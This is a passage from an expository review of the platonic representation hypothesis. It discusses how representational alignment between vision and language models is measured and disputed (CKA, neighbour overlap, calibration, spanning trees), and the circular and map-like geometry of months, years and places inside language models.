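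The larger experiments compared existing networks without calculating any PMI. Huh and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs of places through 78 vision models and measured how much the models' lists of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped. They also counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. But 49 of the 78 models were networks of the same small design, trained by the same method on different sets of images, some of them synthetic. The weaker models may have differed from the stronger ones not only in skill but also in how much their training images resembled ordinary photographs.

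To compare vision with language, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then measured the overlap again, using whichever pair of layers agreed best. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

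The trend was clear, but the top score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models. The trend also depends on the choice of score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after a correction for chance by Gröger and colleagues, the trend remains for nearest neighbours but largely disappears for the overall geometry.

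### Corpus, world statistics and world

Discussions of these results often run together three claims:

1. A model's geometry matches the statistics of its corpus, the body of text it learned from.
2. The statistics of the corpus match the statistics of events in the world.
3. The model represents the world, so its geometry is about things outside the text and can be right or wrong about them.

For the data to determine a model's geometry, the model has to match its corpus, but the corpus does not have to match reality. Suppose a large library of novels were set in a country with a ten-month year. If the associations between the months had the right symmetry, word vectors trained on the novels would place the ten months in a circle. Vectors from a separate training run would form the same circle, even though the calendar does not exist.

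The platonic representation hypothesis adds the other two claims. The idealised argument assumes that the corpus records the world one-to-one, so the two have the same statistics and the learner's PMI table counts as a model of the world. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) make a finer division into five theses: networks share a structure, they share more of it over time, the structure is accurate, it becomes more accurate, and it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the first, reject the fifth, and take no position on the other three. They also complain that Huh and colleagues defend all five without separating them.

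The months are a mixed case. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth, so if they shape writing as Karkada and colleagues suppose, the circle reflects a real cycle, but the division into twelve is a convention. Three other cases show the difference between the claims more clearly.

Whether 17 is prime doesn't depend on the base it is written in, but its last digit does. In base ten, 17, 27 and 37 all end in 7, but in base twelve they are written 15, 23 and 31. Number representations in language models repeat strongly every 10, as a later section reports. This pattern fits the corpus but doesn't correspond to any property of the quantities themselves. Ramidi and Scharp give a similar example with temperature. Going from 5°C to 10°C doubles the number, but on the Fahrenheit scale the same change is from 41 to 50.

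A defender of the hypothesis could answer that base ten is now part of the world. Prices end in 99, people celebrate fiftieth birthdays, and a camera would record both. This answer works if events include people writing numerals, but if events are only groups of objects, base ten is an accident of notation. Huh and colleagues allow the wider reading, in which an event can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. But then a corpus matches the world almost by definition, because writing a word is itself an event, and "a statistical model of reality" means little more than a statistical model of the data.

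A reporter is more likely to write of "about 100" people than of 97 or 103. If writers round to the nearest ten, ten different crowd sizes produce the same word, and the recording is no longer one-to-one. Rounding could also distort the geometry through the neighbouring words. "100" often appears near "about", "roughly" and other round numbers, while "103" seldom does, so a learner might place 100 closer to 200 than to 103, even though a crowd of 100 is closer in size to a crowd of 103. The popularity of "100" need not distort the geometry by itself, because PMI divides by the frequency of each word.

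Many web pages claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, which is false. Pages that repeat the claim and pages that correct it both strengthen the association between "brain" and "ten per cent", because the words occur together in both. Models trained on separate samples of the web would learn the same association, and a better learner would estimate it more exactly without getting any closer to the truth about brains. A large model that processes whole sentences can learn that the claim is false, but only if the correction appears often enough in its training text. Huh and colleagues make a related concession when they say they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately.

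### What agreement between pictures and text adds

Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is stronger evidence than agreement between language models, because photographs don't copy errors from web pages. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that strong models trained on one data set may agree because they have all picked up its quirks. If the data sets differ, agreement is better evidence of something behind the data, and the evidence is better still if one model learned from text and the other from images.

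Even then, the common source need not be a world independent of people. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including the words for serpent and monster, and that pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Texts and pictures agree even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the agreement between texts and pictures to people, who make the texts and most of the pictures and put the patterns of their experience into both. For example, hikers write about mountains and trails together because they encounter them together. This also explains the dragons, since words and drawings can share a pattern that comes from stories.

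The choice of test data matters too. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who advised three of the four MIT researchers, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia captions and pictures contained very similar information by design, while much of what people see and read does not translate so easily between pictures and words. Phillip Isola, the senior member of the MIT group, replied that scientists look for what is universal, so cases where models agree explain more than cases where they differ. That is a reason to study the agreement, but it doesn't show how far the agreement extends beyond captioned pictures.

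A later experiment strengthens the evidence for the agreement itself. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, including Isola, matched pictures to text without using any known pairs. Their method clusters the representations in each model, looks for the matching of clusters that makes the two Gram matrices most alike, and then refines a single rotation from one space to the other. Over 21 combinations of vision and language models, an average of 15.4 per cent of the candidates lay closer to an item than its true match did, compared with 50 per cent for random matching. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, the figure was 0.06 per cent. The geometry alone was therefore enough to find the right region of the other space, but not the exact counterpart.

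### Observations that lose information

As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, their mathematical argument fails when an observation loses information. Their summary of the hypothesis gives the example of the word "apple", which doesn't indicate whether the fruit is red or green. Their paper adds that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

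In the colour example, suppose the red events are split equally between crimson and scarlet, but the word "red" is used for both in the text. Suppose also that crimson with orange makes up 1 per cent of nearby pairs and scarlet with orange 5 per cent, where chance would give 2 per cent for each. In the camera's data, the PMI with orange is then −0.69 for crimson and 0.92 for scarlet, while in the text it is 0.41 for "red". No rotation can turn one point into two, so the camera's geometry and the text's must differ however well both models learn.

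In reply, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models will converge if their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, the representation with less information can align with the richer one only up to a limit. That limit depends on the models' capacity and on the mutual information between the inputs, which is how much one input reveals about the other. This revision is sensible, but they don't calculate the limit for any real data, so a score of 0.16 could be close to it or far below it.

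They did test one consequence by having Llama 3 8B summarize long, detailed image descriptions at various lengths. Longer captions aligned better with the vision models, which is consistent with the idea that the information in a text limits how well it can align. But the instructions asked for as much important visual detail as the length allowed, so the longer summaries were closer to complete descriptions of the pictures. The experiment shows that text aligns better with an image when it describes more of the image, but leaves open how well ordinary writing would align.

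Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of partial agreement in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They generated artificial languages from layered grammars that shared their upper, abstract rules but differed in the lower rules that produce the visible words. Transformers trained separately on two such languages represented translated sentences similarly in their middle layers and less similarly near the input and output. The more rules the languages shared, the stronger the similarity. So two corpora with no words in common can still lead to related geometries if the same hidden process generated both. The hidden process in these experiments was a grammar, which again shows how little we can learn about the shared source from the agreement.

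### What the newer theorems prove

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a version of the hypothesis. They study the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that learns by giving similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. A second term in the loss keeps the model from giving everything the same representation.

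The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the world has finitely many states, and each kind of data renders them one-to-one. Second, the pairs that count as two views of the same thing link the same world states, equally often, in every kind of data. Third, the best solution of the training problem is unique up to rotation. Under these assumptions, models trained separately on text, images or any other kind of data learn the same geometry if each finds its best solution. The proof is short because one-to-one rendering and shared pairs mean that every model solves the same problem in different coordinates.

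Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for one kind of JEPA, which forces every dimension of the representation to have the same variance. Its best solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of a table recording how often training pairs link any two states. Uniqueness requires a gap between the last eigenvalue that the model has room for and the next. For example, the two patterns that put the four seasons in a square had the same eigenvalue, so a model with only one dimension could learn either pattern or a mixture, and two such models might disagree completely.

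If the pairs differ between kinds of data, a further theorem limits the disagreement. The limit grows with the difference between the two tables and shrinks as the gap widens. This makes the idea that similar statistics lead to similar geometry somewhat more precise, but only for this family of models.

The guarantee does not cover language models. Balestriero and LeCun show that the loss for next-word prediction has the form of a JEPA loss, with the text so far as one view and the next word as the other. Both views come from the same document and share its wording and style, which photographs do not contain. They therefore expect language models to use some of their dimensions for style and to align only partly with vision, though they call this a prediction to test, not a consequence of the theorem.

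Their tests support the prediction. On Huh and colleagues' benchmark, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that described the same image, scored 0.184 for alignment with the vision model DINOv2. A next-word model of the same size trained on the same texts scored 0.111, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. A captioning program trained on images with captions wrote most of those texts, so information about pictures entered the training indirectly. In a smaller comparison, replacing the program's captions with paraphrases of the original web text lowered the JEPA's score from 0.107 to 0.060.

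None of these experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly, and real text and images lose information. The theorem also assumes that different kinds of data record the same events with the same pairings, which sceptics question, and derives a shared geometry from that. It doesn't establish whether the web records the world in this way, and in the experiments people or programs had to decide which texts described the same scene.

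An earlier proof gives the training process a larger role. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only multiply and add. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data, learn the same representation in every layer, up to rotation. Most solutions that minimise the loss lack this property, so the data and loss alone do not produce the agreement. The networks reach solutions that have it because they are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights after small random batches of data.

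### Whether geometry can fix what a model represents

Two models could have exactly the same Gram matrix and still represent different things, because the geometry of a set of points doesn't determine what the points represent. The twelve months can form a circle, and so can the twelve hours on a clock face or the twelve notes of the musical scale. If the associations within each set have the same symmetry and fall off at the same rate, the three Gram matrices are identical.

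Looking at more of the space could help distinguish months from hours, since months lie near words for weather and holidays, and hours near words for meals and trains. Schnaus and colleagues recovered rough correspondences from such patterns, but they matched one model's representations to another's. Such a match doesn't establish what either set of representations is about.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that some state in a brain or network occurs when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and under that description there is no error. Correlation alone isn't enough to determine which description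 is right. Gram matrices record only which inputs get similar representations, so two models that both confuse horses with dogs would count as aligned.

Many philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs. In older versions of this view, the function comes from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and feedback can also give a state its function. One would then have to find out how later parts of a model use a representation and which successes and failures depend on it, which can't be learned by comparing geometries.

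Ramidi and Scharp require less. They hold that a word in a model's output has its meaning because patterns in the world caused patterns in human experience, which caused the patterns in the text. A language model trained on human writing would already meet that condition, whether or not anyone had studied how it uses its representations. The two papers disagree about whether language models represent the world, but both deny that alignment shows that models are converging on reality itself. Landau and Keren accept a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models may converge to a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. That structure could include the seasons, but also decimal notation and writers' habits.

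## Whether overall convergence is real depends on how it is measured

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis was that the better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of a vision model. Five papers from 2026 dispute how to interpret this trend. They all accept that the representations of vision and language models match more than those of unrelated models would, but disagree about whether the match covers the whole geometry or only part of it, and whether it keeps growing as models improve.

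### Why larger models score higher by chance

Two models with nothing in common can have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.5, which looks like partial agreement. In February, Gröger and colleagues described two causes, width and depth, which both inflate the score more for larger models.

The width effect arises because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their Gram matrix has large entries on the diagonal, where each vector is multiplied by itself, and entries near zero elsewhere. Two unrelated wide models can therefore both have Gram matrices close to the identity matrix, and the matching diagonals raise their CKA score. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance score grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs.

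Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average score over all the ways of pairing one model's inputs with the other's:

average chance CKA = √(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

D is a model's **effective dimension**, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of its centred Gram matrix divided by the sum of their squares. It is 2 for evenly spaced points on a flat circle and can't exceed n − 1. For random points spread evenly over d dimensions, the formula gives a chance CKA of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.2 for 256 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real representations are spread less evenly, so their chance scores are lower but still tend to rise with width.

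Neighbour overlap has no such problem, because its chance level of k/(n − 1) doesn't depend on the width.

The depth effect comes from the search for matching layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still tend to score higher by chance.

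### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by **calibration**. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the best. Every layer gets the same shuffle. Several hundred repetitions show how high the best score climbs when the pairing means nothing. The threshold τ is the level that about 5 per cent of these scores exceed, and

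calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results set to zero. Perfect agreement still scores 1. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, and a larger one 0.70 against a threshold of 0.64. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the larger model moves from ahead to slightly behind.

They then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs, on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. For each score they calculated its correlation with the language models' capability:

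| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **CKA** | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| **CKA with a built-in correction for chance** | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| **Neighbour overlap, k = 10** | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| **Neighbour overlap, k = 100** | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the rise of CKA with capability, but all 204 pairs still showed agreement significantly above chance on both kinds of score.

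From this contrast Gröger and colleagues drew a narrower hypothesis, which they call the **Aristotelian representation hypothesis** after Plato's student. It holds that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. Their project page describes this as growing agreement on "who is near whom". When they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs and depends on their exact distances, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance would predict after calibration. The new hypothesis is weaker than the platonic one, which covers distances too.

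### The same neighbours at different distances

CKA can be low even when two models agree on every neighbour. Suppose both represent the words "mouse", "rat", "cat" and "horse". Model A puts them on a line in order of size, at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Model B puts them at the corners of a slightly lopsided tetrahedron, in which each distance is 10 plus a tenth of the distance in A:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
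|---|---|---|
| **mouse, rat** | 1 | 10.1 |
| **rat, cat** | 2 | 10.2 |
| **mouse, cat** | 3 | 10.3 |
| **cat, horse** | 4 | 10.4 |
| **rat, horse** | 6 | 10.6 |
| **mouse, horse** | 7 | 10.7 |

The six pairs of words have the same order of distance in both models, so neighbour overlap is perfect for every k. But in A the horse is seven times as far from the mouse as the rat is, and in B it is only 6 per cent farther. The CKA of the two models is 0.63. By the formula above, the average over all 24 ways of matching A's words with B's is 0.58, so CKA barely reflects the models' agreement.

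With only four words, distances can change a lot without changing their order, but large sets leave less room. According to *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), the number of constraints grows at least as the cube of the number of points, and under suitable conditions the order of the distances fixes the geometry up to rotation, reflection and size as the number of points grows without limit. But Shi and colleagues note that results of this kind assume both models use the same small number of dimensions. Model B avoids the constraints by using three dimensions where A uses one. With 1,023 dimensions, the same construction works for 1,024 words on a line, and CKA falls towards 0.03 as B's distances become closer to equal.

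Real vision and language models are related less neatly than A and B. Shi and colleagues tried to predict the squared distances in one model from those in the other, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never falls. The curve explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy, or less. Most of the discrepancy that remained after fitting the straight line was irregular, with some pairs too close and others too far apart, so the mismatch is not just a smooth stretching that keeps the distances in the same order.

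### Fifteen million captions

Neighbour overlap had survived calibration, but in April Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 pictures are too few to test whether two models agree on anything subtle. In such a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbours may not resemble it much.

They kept the 1,024 pictures and captions as queries and searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to one million Wikipedia pairs and 15 million pairs from the web. The vision model was DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

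| Neighbours counted | Overlap among 1,024 pairs | Overlap among 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| **1** | 0.058 | 0.001 |

They illustrate the fall with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose. Both matches are good, but they belong to different pictures. The size of the collection alone doesn't destroy agreement, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same collections.

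The overlap between vision and language also held steady as the collection grew when the neighbours compared were always the nearest 1 per cent. Among a million pairs, the capability trend vanished with ten neighbours but returned with the nearest 1 per cent. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement of the Aristotelian hypothesis is itself coarse. They think the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

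They also checked whether the trend had continued since 2024, using 55 language models and the original Wikipedia pictures. On tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, newer models did not follow the older models' trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. On two measures closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

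Even within one data set, the measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of score. In a further experiment, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. By CKA, vision and language models agreed 83 to 92 per cent as well as two vision models did. By representational similarity analysis, which ranks all the distances, they agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well. Three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, and the models agreed well along those three. Longer captions raised the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't fully explain the remaining disagreement.

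One of their results fits the conclusion less well. When they ranked distances only among pictures of the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. That share was larger than when they used all the pictures together. If the models differed mainly in fine detail, one would expect it to be smaller.

### Spanning trees

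Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with a global score that depends on them. The contrast they found could therefore come from either the scale of the scores or their use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, which appeared in September, separates these explanations by using a global score that ignores distances.

This score uses the **minimum spanning tree**, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. For the four animals, the links are mouse–rat, rat–cat and cat–horse in both models, so the tree overlap is perfect even though the distances differ. Over the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. On this evidence, convergence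 extends to global structure if we compare which items are linked and ignore the lengths of the links.

A second set of scores included the lengths again, so a shared link counted fully only if it had the same length in both models, relative to each model's overall scale. At one fairly strict setting, a link whose lengths differed by 1 per cent counted for 37 per cent of a full match, and one whose lengths differed by 5 per cent counted for less than 1 per cent. Neighbour overlap then fell to 5.8 per cent of its original value and tree overlap to 5.5 per cent. Some fall was inevitable, since the rule can only lower the scores, and few people would expect a picture model and a text model to match distances to within 1 per cent. Overlap also rose less steeply with model size as the rule became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself.

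The tree result is weaker evidence of global convergence than it appears because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of any tree, and in the vision and language models they made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would explain much of the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join clusters of neighbours, also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

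### A lattice of criteria

In October, Shi and colleagues argued that much of the conflict arises because studies test different things. They treat each test as a criterion that a pair of models passes or fails, and call one criterion stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second.

For exact matches, two models with the same order of distances also have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. But models with the same neighbours can have different spanning trees, and vice versa, so the criteria form a branching order instead of a single scale. This kind of order is called a **lattice**, in which any two criteria have a weakest criterion that is stronger than both and a strongest one that is weaker than both. The idealised form of the platonic hypothesis is that distances are equal, which is the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it came from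 neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest. The order is less tidy for approximate matches. Two models can pass a loose test of distances but fail a strict test of neighbours because two items were almost tied for tenth place.

What a given number of neighbours measures also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest 1 per cent, but among 15 million they are the closest 0.00007 per cent. Suppose two models' distances from a given picture differ by up to 0.1. If the eleventh neighbour is 0.5 farther from the picture than the tenth, both models list the same ten. In a denser collection, where that gap is 0.001, the same differences between the models move many items in or out of the list. A test with a fixed k therefore depends on finer differences in distance as the collection grows.

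Shi and colleagues measured how the overlap between models' nearest neighbours changed as a collection of captioned photographs grew from 256 to 16,384. With ten neighbours per item, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models and hardly at all for pairs of small language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Scores for 10 and 100 neighbours were within 4 per cent of each other when both covered the same share of the collection. The collapse in *Back into Plato's Cave* is therefore at least partly because a fixed number of neighbours is a smaller share of a larger collection.

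Koepke and colleagues had themselves described the larger collections as finer tests, so the remaining disagreement is about what the failure means. Two models with the same representation would give each item the same neighbours at every scale, and vision and language models don't. That counts against full convergence, but there could still be real agreement at coarser scales, and that agreement could still grow.

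### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned the finding that calibration largely removes the CKA trend. The problem occurs when calibration is applied to the best score over many layers. Suppose a model's middle layer has a CKA of 0.70 with some vision model, where chance would give 0.30. Another layer has a much higher effective dimension, so its score is 0.66 but its chance level is 0.64. Calibration compares the best real score, 0.70 from the middle layer, with the best shuffled score, about 0.64 from the other layer. The result is (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.17, although the middle layer scored 0.40 above its own chance level. If the highest chance level rises faster than the best real score as models grow, the calibrated score can fall with size.

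To see how often this happens, they calibrated the best CKA in four families of language models. The trend here is the rank correlation between a model's size and its score, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **BLOOMZ** | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| **LLaMA-1** | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| **OpenLLaMA** | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| **Pythia** | 0.93 | 0.89 |

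The trend disappeared, shrank or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. The loss of the CKA trend may therefore result from searching for the best layer. They regard global convergence as an open question.

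Shi and colleagues' results are too weak to establish the opposite conclusion. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the sign flipped and the trend came out at −0.88. Their results for CKA with a built-in correction for chance are hard to reconcile with those of Gröger and colleagues. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved the trend by no more than 0.06 in any of the four families, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. One difference is that Gröger and colleagues correlated scores with capability across all families at once, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family.

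The result can also depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues limited extreme coordinates before comparing models, and later studies of the trend mostly did the same. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The neighbour-overlap trend had remained after every calibration, so this reversal is a reason for caution about both scores.

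### Cleaner captions

The latest reply, from November, concerns the claim that newer language models no longer follow the trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected the captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several sets of captioned pictures, and correlated neighbour overlap with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

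| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| **Long descriptions written by people** | 0.66 |
| **The same descriptions, cut to a tenth of their length** | 0.59 |
| **Wikipedia captions** | 0.46 |
| **Short captions written by a program** | 0.26 |

The correlation of 0.66 was the same after calibration, while the one of 0.26 could easily be chance. Since the shortened descriptions did nearly as well as the full ones, length can't be the main reason for the difference. Herbst and colleagues attribute the difference to how clean and informative the captions are. The trend also depends on which ability is tested. Alignment on the long descriptions correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems.

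With good captions, the best overlap between a vision model and a language model was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The 0.3 is about twice the 0.16 found in 2024, though the models and pictures were different. Herbst and colleagues compared ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures, as Huh and colleagues had, so their results show that the coarse trend continues in newer models. They did not search larger collections or measure CKA, so the objections about fine detail and global geometry remain.

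### From mixed pictures to the months

The dispute matters directly to the platonic hypothesis, because a shared model of reality should make whole geometries agree. It matters much less to the argument that the statistics of text lead models to arrange the months in a circle. That argument predicts the shape of one small set of related words, while the scores in these papers are averages across a thousand or more pictures and captions on all sorts of subjects.

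Suppose the twelve months were among 1,024 mixed inputs. Their inner products with one another would fill 144 of the Gram matrix's roughly one million entries, about 0.014 per cent. Scrambling the months in one model could therefore barely change the CKA. Conversely, two models could both arrange the months in a perfect circle and still get a low CKA, because they differ in how they relate months to bridges, dogs and football clubs. So neither a high overall score nor a low one shows whether two models have the same circle. This is an inference from how the scores work, since none of these papers tested the months or any similar set of words.

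Most of the disputed comparisons also pair a language model with a vision model, while the month circle is shared by language models. Language models agree with one another far more than they do with vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered captions within each ImageNet class and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. Similar training text could explain that, but so could similar architectures and training methods.

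The width effect also affects small sets of words, where it is strongest. If the twelve months were placed at random in 2,304 dimensions, separately in two unrelated models, their CKA would be above 0.99. The CKA of 0.96 between the month geometries of the invented texts with a wide and a narrow kernel needs the same correction. By the formula from Shi and colleagues, shuffling the months in one of them would still give a chance level of 0.60 on average. Keeping only the two components that form the circle lowers the chance level to 0.18.

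## Months, years and places across models and texts

The evidence that different models arrange calendar words in the same circle comes mostly from studies that plot the representations of a few models and leave the reader to judge the shape by eye, but some studies measure the shape.

### How the circles and maps turned up

Engels and colleagues searched for any concept that a model spreads over more than one direction. They used a **sparse autoencoder**, a network that rewrites a model's representations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. A concept laid out on a circle should need many entries that point in similar directions, so they sorted the dictionary for GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters of similar entries and rebuilt the representations from one cluster at a time. In three clusters, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century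 each appeared in order around a loop. On a score for how hard a cluster is to split into simpler features, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The same search in Mistral 7B found weekdays and months. People picked out the loops by eye, but the clustering used no information about the calendar.

The researchers then intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models worked on calendar problems. In a prompt about January, for example, they moved the representation to April's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for April almost as much as copying the whole layer from an April prompt. GPT-2 also has a month circle, but it solved only 10 of the 144 month problems, compared with 143 for Llama and 125 for Mistral. A model can evidently learn the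 circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic, which fits the idea that the circle comes from the text better than the idea that it comes from the arithmetic.

The first maps came from linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places and events through Meta's Llama 2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted linear probes to the representation at the end of each name and recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. A linear probe can recover coordinates even if the model's map is stretched, so this result shows that the coordinates are present but not what shape the map has. All these models also belong to one family.

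### Theory, Wikipedia and Gemma side by side

Karkada and colleagues compared the shapes their theory predicts to those of word vectors from Wikipedia and of representations in trained networks. They used Gemma 2 2B as the network for the months and the years 1700 to 2020. For the 48 contiguous US states, they added EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter Google model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

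Years differ from months because the first and the last don't meet, so the waves need not complete whole cycles. If association falls off exponentially with the gap in years, the first component is still a sine wave and the second a cosine wave, but their wavelengths depend on the width of the kernel. For an invented width of 80 years, the theory gives these positions:

| Year | 1st component | 2nd component |
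|---|---|---|
| **1700** | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| **1780** | −0.77 | −0.05 |
| **1860** | 0 | 0.75 |
| **1940** | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| **2020** | 0.64 | −0.58 |

The points for the years trace a horseshoe whose ends curl inwards, and the later components add ripples. The plots for the Wikipedia vectors and for Gemma show much the same shape, with some local distortions. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years don't follow the pattern of the others. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar regardless of how often writers mention those years together.

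For the states, the theory assumes that the association between two states falls off exponentially with the distance between them. The leading components should then change slowly across the country, and the plots show this for the word vectors and both networks. Karkada and colleagues chose the two constants of this model by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

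Slow waves also explain why the probes for places and dates work. A sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of the components can approximate a coordinate. For evenly spaced points, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components.

They describe the match between theory and models as excellent for months and years and good for the states. They judge this from plots and give no score for how closely the word vectors agree with either network. The comparison covers a wide range of complexity, from word counts to a transformer, but hardly any range of developers, because both networks come from Google's Gemma line.

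### Order, spacing and shape in other models

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured distances along the curves by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and taking the shortest route through the links. In GPT-2 small, the twentieth-century years came in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart. Placing each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, gave distances that had a correlation of 0.99 with those along the curve. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

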